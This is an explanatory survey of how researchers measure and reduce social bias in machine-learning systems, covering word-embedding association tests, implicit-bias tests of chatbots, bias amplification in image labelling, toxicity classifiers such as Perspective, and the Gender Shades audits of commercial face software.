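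A correlation of 0.90 between the vectors' scores and the percentage of women in each occupation does not show that the vectors are unbiased, even in the statistical sense of giving accurate estimates. It shows only that the scores rise with the percentages in a fairly straight line. Suppose three occupations are 20%, 50% and 80% female. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 correlate perfectly with those figures, and so do scores of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so the correlation does not show whether the vectors exaggerate the differences between occupations. Some of the other results cannot be compared with official statistics at all, since there are none on how pleasant a group's names are.

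Even an accurate association can lead to mistakes about individuals. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search for computer science doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 nearly identical student pages. Word vectors can improve such a search by linking "graduate research assistant" with "PhD student". But they also place computing terms closer to male names, so John's page would rank above Mary's. Mary's page already shows that she is a computer science student, so the share of women in computing adds no useful information. An accurate association seems to become a harmful bias when it overrides or distorts what is known about an individual.

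Lewis and Lupyan (2020) found that people's implicit gender associations were stronger in countries whose languages more strongly link men with careers and women with family. They considered this consistent with language shaping people's judgements, although a correlation across languages cannot prove that it does. If it does, text that accurately reflects who does which jobs today may also help to keep those jobs divided by sex.

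### Do the scores predict bias in applications?

By 2020, WEAT had become a common way to measure a system's bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers at leading conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its extension to sentences. They knew of no earlier research confirming that a lower score led to less bias in the programs that used the vectors, so they tested this.

The researchers trained word vectors with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They changed either the training text or the finished vectors to make the stereotypes weaker in some versions and stronger in others. They then built each version into programs for hate-speech detection, in English and Spanish, and for coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun refers to. This gave them hundreds of trained models to compare. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she"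 is the farmer, but a program that relies on stereotypes may choose the nurse. For each program, the researchers measured gaps in precision and recall between groups, such as between hate speech aimed at women and hate speech aimed at men.

WEAT had no consistent relationship with these gaps across the conditions. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText, which builds vectors partly from fragments of words. The overall results showed no relationship for English hate speech, and none of the overall correlations for Spanish was positive. The choice of algorithm could also reverse a bias. With unaltered vectors, precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women when using fastText, but 4 points lower when using word2vec.

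The partial success with coreference came about because the WEAT lists and the coreference sentences both concern gender and careers. Moving "she" closer to "farmer" directly helps with a sentence about a female farmer, but it is less clear why it should help a program recognise abuse on Twitter.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalyzed this point with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests, so that both measured the same bias. The correlations were then moderate to high for coreference but still close to zero for hate speech. Even vectors with a WEAT score of 0 left a gap of about 0.1 in the coreference program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so a developer who relied on WEAT alone could have concluded that the program was fair.

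Studies of language models' internal vectors fit this pattern. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers used the same dataset for both. When the internal measure used a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) trained five language models to guess people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in the guesses, and some other measures correlated much less. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

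The tests remain useful for studying culture. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, argue that word vectors give valid and reliable estimates of the biases in a body of text, including changes over time. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also accept this use. A historian can learn something from WEAT about how newspapers wrote about women, but a company checking whether its hate-speech filter is fair should test the filter itself.

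### Indirect tests of language models

Outsiders often cannot inspect the vectors inside a commercial chatbot, and developers train chatbots to avoid openly prejudiced answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on direct tests, correctly choosing "not enough info" 98% of the time on one set of questions that invited a stereotype but gave too little information to answer them. Bai, Wang and colleagues tried an indirect approach modelled on the IAT in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). The final version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

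Their prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and asks it to write one label after each word. Half the words fit a stereotype about one group and half fit a stereotype about the other. The score is

bias = share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype − 1

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. In one typical answer, GPT-4 gave seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for a score of 1.

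According to the 2024 preprint, the team used 33,600 different prompts to test eight models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed 19 of them. Scores were highest for race, and the larger models tended to score higher than the smaller ones.

Some of the highest scores may overstate the prejudice. "Black" and "dark" have negative meanings unrelated to race, as in "a dark day". The bias was weaker when the labels were African or Arab names, and the test found none for Asian or Hispanic names. The task also encourages the model to split the words cleanly into two groups. Even a slight association could then decide which group gets which label and produce an extreme score, much as a WEAT effect size can be large when the underlying differences are small.

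Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. They asked the models to write short profiles of two people, such as Julia and Ben, and then to choose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. The models again followed 19 of the 21 stereotypes on average, though less strongly than in the word test. The models refused to answer about 20% of the time. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a White candidate for an executive's.

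When GPT-4 did the word task and the decision task in one prompt, a rise in the word score from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to 73%. The word score predicted decisions better than a measure based on vectors. But the model's word list was still in its context when it made the decision, so part of the link may come from keeping the decision consistent with the list.

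GPT-4 was much less biased when asked about one person at a time than when asked to choose between two. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study the humanities. Choosing between two people brings out more bias partly because the model has to give one of them the better job. That makes the test relevant to ranking job applicants, but less relevant to a chatbot that advises one student.

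Later studies have repeated the word test on other models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used it in medical settings and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 runs. Scores were again highest for race, at 0.61, and larger models again scored higher, with 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for a small Qwen model. Individual answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.71), so a test needs many runs.

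Changes in how people use a model may weaken the associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bias falls selectively when models reason before answering. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when asked whether it could be wrong. GPT-4 had mostly failed to detect such bias when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its answers, so the wording of the request or the model version seems to matter.

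*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that a model's associations with status do not reliably predict whether bias reaches its decisions. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found the same difficulty with word vectors. Bai and colleagues described their word test as a first indicator of a problem. They did not necessarily want models to score zero, because a model with no knowledge of stereotypes might be unable to recognise them. To find out whether a model treats job applicants unfairly, a developer has to test how it compares applicants.

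## Controlled experiments: image labelling and toxic-comment scoring

Dataset audits and association tests examine existing datasets and models, whereas in a controlled experiment researchers train the model themselves. They therefore know what it was trained on and can change one factor while keeping the rest fixed. Around 2017, these experiments dealt with two tasks, labelling photographs and scoring online comments for toxicity.

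### A model more skewed than its data

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compared the gender skew of two image collections with the skew of models trained on them. The first collection, imSitu, has about 125,000 photographs, each labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and with who or what plays each part in it, such as the cook (the "agent"). The team kept 212 activities that mostly involve people, which left roughly 60,000 photographs. The second collection, Microsoft's MS-COCO, labels objects but doesn't separate men from women. The team took gender from the captions, dropped pictures whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept 66 kinds of object that often appear with people.

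For each activity or object they calculated a bias score:

bias towards men = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

A score above 0.5 means that men predominate, as they did for 64.6% of the activities in imSitu and 86.6% of the objects in COCO. Shopping, microwaving and washing leaned towards women, while driving, shooting and coaching leaned heavily towards men.

The team then had the trained models label new pictures and calculated the same scores from the models' answers. They measured bias amplification for each activity by taking the gender that predominated in the training data and subtracting its share there from its share in the predictions. The mean amplification is the average of these differences over all activities.

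Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training data but only 16% in the model's predictions, so women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 0.17. (The figures for cooking in the paper's abstract, 33% and 68%, are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) For serving, the men's share fell from 40% to 12%. For tuning, as in tuning an instrument, it rose from 88% to 100%.

The mean amplification was 0.050 for imSitu's activities and 0.036 for COCO's objects, although a table in the paper gives 0.032 for COCO. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the mean was higher, at 0.072, for activities that were at least 70% one gender to begin with.

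### Why the skew grows

The likely reason is that a model has to give one answer even when the picture is unclear. Suppose it must label the cook's gender in 200 pictures, 134 of women and 66 of men. In half of them the person is easy to see, and the model correctly labels 67 women and 33 men. In the other half the person is blurred or facing away, and the model can detect only that somebody is cooking. Two thirds of the cooks in its training data were women, so it labels all 100 of these pictures "woman", the best guess for each. In total, it labels 167 cooks as women and 33 as men. The men's share drops from 33% to 16.5%, which is close to the real result, though the proportion of unclear pictures is invented for this example.

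A model could avoid amplification by guessing "man" for a random third of the unclear pictures, but it would then be right about only 56% of them, compared with 67% if it always guessed "woman". Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours amplification.

An experiment by Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, supports this explanation. They trained models to predict both the objects and the person's gender in COCO's pictures, with the people covered to different degrees. The models relied more on the objects when less of the person was visible. The measure of how far the objects skewed the gender predictions rose from 0.027 with the original pictures to 0.043 with visual noise over the people and 0.049 with the people fully masked, though the difference between the last two is too small to be sure of.

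A model that never made mistakes would therefore not amplify bias, although its predictions could still violate demographic parity. Zhao's figures also partly reflect how hard the tasks were in 2017. The imSitu model scored only about 24% on the standard accuracy measure, which requires the right activity as well as the right person or thing in a role. A better model would have to guess less often and would probably amplify bias less.

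### Constraints on the whole set of predictions

Zhao and colleagues tried to correct the predictions without retraining the model. For every activity, they required the share of men in the predictions to be within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. These constraints are "corpus-level" because a share can only be checked across many pictures.

Take the lower limit for cooking, 28%. If the model labels M men and W women as cooking, the constraint is M ≥ 0.28 × (M + W), which is the same as

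0.28 × W − 0.72 × M ≤ 0

Trying every combination of labels for thousands of pictures would take far too long. The team used a standard shortcut called Lagrangian relaxation, which turns each constraint into a price, λ, for breaking it. All the prices start at zero, and the program repeats three steps:

1. It labels each picture separately, choosing the answer with the best score after prices. Every "woman cooking" costs 0.28λ and every "man cooking" earns 0.72λ.
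2. It counts the labels and works out the left side of the constraint.
3. It multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to λ, which can't go below zero.

Suppose the first round gives 84 women and 16 men. The left side is 23.5 − 11.5 = 12, so λ becomes 1.2, and changing a label from "woman" to "man" now gains 1.2. Because the model's scores are logarithms of probabilities, this gain corresponds to a factor of about 3.3 (e to the power 1.2). In the second round, the program labels a cook as a man unless the model gave "woman" more than 3.3 times the probability of "man", so clear pictures of women keep their label. If too many labels change, the left side becomes negative and λ falls again. The program stops when every constraint holds, or after 100 rounds.

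These are the results on the test pictures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| imSitu: mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| imSitu: activities outside the margin | 149 | 102 |
| imSitu: accuracy | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO: mean amplification | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| COCO: objects outside the margin | 38 | 16 |
| COCO: accuracy (mean average precision) | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The method removed 40% to 48% of the amplification with almost no loss of accuracy, but it left many constraints unmet. The men's share of cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, well short of the required 28%. The method works on a batch of pictures and assumes that the batch has the same mix of men and women as the training data. An app that labels one photograph at a time would have to reuse score adjustments from an earlier batch.

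Even complete success would only have restored the skew of the training data, with two women cooking for every man. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) likewise notes that reducing amplification lowers bias only to the level already in the training set. That is a reasonable aim for labelling photographs, because if two thirds of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, correct labels will show the same proportion. It is a poor aim for a model that learns from an employer's past hiring decisions, since those decisions may have been biased.

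### Which way the bias runs

Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in Zhao's measure, two of which change how the COCO result looks. The measure counts an object as male if men appear in more than half of its pictures, but COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as male, even though ovens are associated with women relative to the whole collection, where men's share is 71%. The model exaggerated this association by cutting men's share of the oven pictures by 10 percentage points, which the measure recorded as an improvement.

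The measure also can't show which prediction is at fault. Zhao and colleagues had reported that keyboards became more male in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky separated two possible causes by comparing the predictions with the correct labels:

| | Correct labels | Model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men's pictures with a keyboard | 0.32% | 0.20% |
| Share of keyboard pictures with a man | 70% | 78% |

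A keyboard in the image made the model more likely to label the person a man. A man in the image did not make it more likely to detect a keyboard, and if anything it detected too few. Improving the object detector would therefore not have helped, but a developer who does not need gender labels can avoid the problem by leaving them out.

Their replacement measure reports the two directions separately and compares each group with its overall share of the data, so ovens count as female.

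They also noticed that the COCO model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cut-off for "man" until the overall share was right was enough to reduce Zhao's measure of amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, a much bigger drop than the corpus-level constraints produced. So most of the COCO amplification seems to come from a general tendency to predict "man" rather than from 66 separate stereotypes. Errors in opposite directions can still average out to near zero, as with the ovens. A general tendency to predict "man" also can't explain the cooking result in imSitu, where the model labelled too few men.

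Two training runs that differ only in their random starting numbers usually reach about the same accuracy but can differ a lot on measures of fairness. Wang and Russakovsky checked 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no margin of error. Zhao's results table also has none.

Low amplification also does not prove that a model is fair. When Wang and Russakovsky applied their measure to the crime-prediction tool COMPAS, amplification was close to zero at nearly every cut-off, but the gap in false positive rates between racial groups remained large.

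### Amplification in models that write and draw

Measuring amplification in a language model requires choosing a baseline, because a sentence with a missing word has no correct answer, whereas a photograph of a cook shows either a man or a woman. Wang and Russakovsky tested which pronouns a fill-in-the-blank model chose for various occupations, and compared the same predictions with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 relative to US employment statistics. The negative value would mean that the model was less stereotyped than the labour market.

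Image generators have a similar problem, because a short prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, trace the bias of these models to this ambiguity, which is similar to that of Zhao's unclear photographs. Their program repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the ones that produce the most biased pictures. It measures bias by comparing the pictures with a language model's variations on the prompt, so the measurement depends on how diverse those variations are.

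The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which about 10% of the images generated from the prompt "engineer" showed women, compared with 25% in the training data. Guessing may not fully explain the gap. If captions tend to mention gender when an engineer is a woman, as the theory of reporting bias suggests, then captions that say only "engineer" mostly accompany pictures of men. The fair comparison would be with training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

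### Ratings from men and from women

Toxicity scoring also lacks a correct answer, here because people disagree about what is rude. Jigsaw's Perspective grew out of a joint project with the Wikimedia Foundation, in which paid raters judged comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors talk to each other. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) used 100,000 of these comments to test whether it matters who the raters are.

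Ten people had rated each comment on a five-point scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy contribution". About 56% of the raters were men and 29% women, and the rest gave another answer or none. Binns and colleagues kept the comments that both men and women had rated. For each comment, they drew ten of the men's ratings at random, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. They did the same with the women's ratings and with a balanced mix. They repeated this ten times for each group, which produced 30 training sets, and trained a simple classifier on each. The comments and training method were the same throughout, so the classifiers differed only in whose ratings they were trained on.

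On average, women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did, and they agreed with each other a little less (0.468 against 0.494 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This is the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught:

| | Tested on men's ratings | Tested on women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Trained on women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

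Changing the training ratings made a difference of one percentage point. Changing the ratings used for the test made a difference of four. Both kinds of classifier missed more of what women considered toxic, and they were about equally good at passing comments that each group considered harmless. (The paper describes the result as more false positives on women's judgements, but its own rates point to more missed comments.)

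Binns and colleagues said both kinds of classifier could be considered unfair to women. That may be too strong, because women's ratings were also noisier. Each comment had fewer female raters, so the ten draws often repeated the same few women, and an average of a few opinions is harder for any classifier to predict. Binns and colleagues did not intend to draw general conclusions about gender, which they chose mainly because it gave them large groups of equal size. They thought other divisions, such as politics, would often matter more to a website. They also argued more broadly that no classifier of offensiveness can be neutral, since it has to be built on somebody's standards. Developers can use the experiment's method to check whose standards a classifier follows, if they have recorded who rated each comment.

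### The word "gay"

Early classifiers from the same Wikipedia project gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) at Jigsaw looked for the cause. They had the training data of 127,820 comments.

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in the training set but only 0.5% of all training comments. About 9.6% of the test comments were toxic. If the training set had a similar share, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier that treats the word as a sign of toxicity would often be right about such comments. "Homosexual" and "queer" were also more common in toxic comments than in the training set overall, while "atheist" and "feminist" were not.

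To measure the effect, the team put 50 identity words into sentence templates, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. "I am a … person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever word fills the gap, and "… people are gross and universally terrible" is always toxic. Because only the identity word changes within a template, any difference in a classifier's errors between words must come from the word itself. Google researchers Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues made similar comparisons in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), noting that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic.

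Dixon and colleagues based their main measure on equalized odds. For each identity word, they took the absolute difference between the false positive rate for sentences with that word and the rate for all the template sentences, then added up the differences. They did the same with false negatives. Each total is zero when that rate is the same for every word.

To reduce the bias, they added harmless examples to the training data. They took 4,620 passages containing the affected words from Wikipedia articles and assumed these passages were non-toxic. When people checked 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic. For each word, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the data as a whole. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages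 from Wikipedia articles added instead. They trained each version ten times.

| | Original data | Random passages added | Passages with identity words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Total differences in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total differences in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

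AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The totals in the lower rows are larger than 50 words could produce in one run, so they apparently cover all ten runs. On that reading, a typical word's false positive rate was 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the remedy and 11 points away after it, so most of the gap remained despite the improvement.

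The control makes this result convincing. Adding random clean passages did not help, so the benefit came from the balance of identity words and not simply from more clean text. An outsider could have discovered that Perspective gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score, but could not have found out why or tested a repair.

Dixon and colleagues distinguished a biased score from an unfair result. Suppose a classifier scores every comment with the word "gay" too high. A website that deletes high-scoring comments will make it hard to discuss the subject. But if moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with the word "gay" will appear sooner than others.

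### What template sentences miss

Jigsaw used this remedy in later versions of Perspective. Template sentences are short and blunt, so it was unclear how much they revealed about real comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), and had people record which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them. People can recognise that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay couples, but a search for identity words would miss it.

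They compared Perspective's first version with its sixth, which included the remedy. One of their measures was how often a toxic comment that didn't mention a group scored higher than a harmless comment that did. It replaced pinned AUC, a measure from the 2017 paper that turned out to depend on what share of the comments mentioning a group were toxic. This was a serious drawback because 28% of the comments that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

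The real comments revealed more bias than the templates did, although the same groups were worst affected in both. Harmless comments about Black, gay or Jewish people tended to score too high, while comments about men, Christians or Asian people were affected least. In comments of under 100 characters, the sixth version was better than the first for most groups. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The remedy may not have carried over to longer comments, but those also had less bias to remove, and Jigsaw had added most of the extra text at short lengths. Scores for comments about Black people did not improve even at short lengths, and Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for that group.

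The remedy therefore worked only where Jigsaw had applied it, which is a weakness of any method that starts from a list of words. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) tested names that no such list would include. One toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69.

### Dialect

A comment can also reveal its writer's group without naming any group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. They gave Perspective pairs of sentences that mean the same thing to speakers of the dialect. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%.

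To find out where such scores come from, they examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used for training, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. Another program estimated from the wording how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. The more likely it was, the more often raters had labelled the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger).

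The team then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of White users. Its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have seen no disadvantage. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all of them.

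Both classifiers from Sap's study also rated other tweets by people who had stated their race. The one trained on the smaller collection was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. Treating this gap as bias assumes that such tweets are not more offensive on average, which Sap and colleagues said they could not verify. The link was weaker with Perspective, whose scores correlated with the dialect at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two training collections, which are full of swearing and insults, but at only about 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The dramatic pairs of sentences are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would have been affected.

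Sap and colleagues then ran an experiment on raters, asking them to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the likely dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. Raters thought 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend somebody when they saw the text alone, compared with 33.1% when they saw the dialect and 30.1% when they saw the race. This suggests that part of the bias comes from asking people to judge a sentence without knowing who wrote it. But the instructions for the second and third groups also explained that some words are harmless when Black people use them, so some raters may have followed that hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

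Raters' beliefs also affect their ratings. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist, while the raters' own race made no difference to how they judged the dialect. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the raters with higher scores were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring a more diverse group of raters may therefore not be enough to prevent biased ratings.

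Better ratings may not be enough either. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cited Zhao's study and warned that a classifier could exaggerate a link between dialect and abuse even if every label were correct. The classifier could rely on dialect when a tweet is ambiguous, just as an image labeller could rely on the link between cooking and gender when a photograph of a cook is unclear.

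### The end of Perspective

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The New York Times used it to moderate readers' comments.

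Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and concluded that it still flagged too much African American English and too many posts by or about LGBT people, while missing much of the hatred aimed at minorities. It also did worse in some other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw never published details of its raters, so outsiders could measure these gaps but couldn't tell whether the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments had caused them.

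The gaps also affect language models. Developers, including Google and DeepMind, used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data. Because Perspective over-flagged certain communities, this removed more of their writing, and models trained on the remaining text will probably handle their language less well. Researchers then used Perspective to grade the finished models, so a model that shared its errors would still get a good grade.

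The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the service, sometimes without announcing it. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a standard toxicity test. Nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements after the closure, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

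They caution that Perspective may look worse than its rivals because Jigsaw was unusually open about its failures. The most popular free alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant, and it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Newer tools, such as Llama Guard, let users define harmful content in the prompt, so users set the standard, as the raters did for Perspective.

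## Outside tests of products sold or released by laboratories

Most commercial AI is as closed to outsiders as Perspective was. In an outside test, the tester sends examples to a product, records its answers and counts the mistakes. The company provides only what any customer gets, so the tester has to supply a benchmark, a set of examples with known correct answers. To compare groups, the tester also needs to know who belongs to which group, but photographs rarely come with skin colour labels.

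An outside test measures the product customers buy, including any corrections the company made after training. It cannot show whether a mistake came from the training data, the objective or a cut-off the company chose. Laboratories also test their own products, with better access, but they decide which results to publish.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that some face software could not detect dark-skinned faces like hers, as O'Brien (2019) reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI*. She and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research then tested three commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned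 women made up 4.4% of the first, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse.

They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. These pictures were public, and the names and titles helped to establish each person's gender. The members came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all had a high share of women in parliament. Three people, including both researchers, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker", so that a portrait graded one step off would usually stay in the right group.

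In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, whose product is called Face++. These are the shares of each group that the services misclassified:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
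| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the Microsoft and IBM figures add up only if they are plain shares of each group.)

A customer who knew only that Microsoft's service was 93.7% accurate might have thought it good enough for everybody. Breaking the result down by gender or skin type alone also understates the problem, since the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. If Microsoft's error rates for the four groups had stayed the same on the older US government collection, where 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men, its overall error would have been about 2% instead of 6.3%.

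Poorer photo quality in the African portraits is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this by repeating the analysis on South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent, high-resolution portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. The comparison is somewhat limited because only about 27 of the 437 South Africans were lighter-skinned women.

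The test does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender, such as hairstyles, that were rare in the training data. None of the companies described that data. The services offered only the labels "male" and "female", so the test could not cover anyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru had included Face++ partly because earlier research found that face recognition systems from Asia did better on Asian faces, but their benchmark couldn't check this because its six countries have few people of East Asian descent.

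### The retest

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and a small firm, Kairos.

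| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three original companies reduced errors most for the group that had the highest error rates, and none lost accuracy overall. Microsoft's new error rates suggest that near-perfect prediction is possible for clear portraits, in which case fairness criteria need not conflict.

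The companies named in the first audit did much better in the retest than Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named. Communications of the ACM notes that this does not prove the audit caused the improvement, since nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos performed in 2017, and they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The audit probably helped, given the timing and the fact that IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. It is less clear whether the improvement extends to other photographs. The companies did not have the benchmark itself, but the paper contained enough information to rebuild it and tune a product to those faces.

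Measured error rates depend heavily on how mistakes are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark, about a fifth of the rate that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the outside test counted every answer.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon was selling its service, Rekognition, to police forces, and it attacked the retest in public. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, by the head of AI at Amazon's cloud business, Matt Wood, made four main points:

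- Guessing gender is facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person and relies on different technology.
- The researchers did not say what confidence threshold they used. Amazon told police to act only on matches with at least 99% confidence.
- They tested an old version, which Amazon had updated in November 2018.
- Amazon's own test of the new version, on 12,000 pictures of men and women from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in the accuracy of gender classification. A recognition test with parliamentary portraits and a million other faces produced no false matches at the 99% threshold.

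Twenty-six researchers replied, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, they argued that bias in one kind of face software is a reason to worry about the other. They also pointed out that the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, one of Rekognition's two known police customers, admitted that it did not use the recommended threshold. They objected that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, because skin type can vary widely within an ethnic group.

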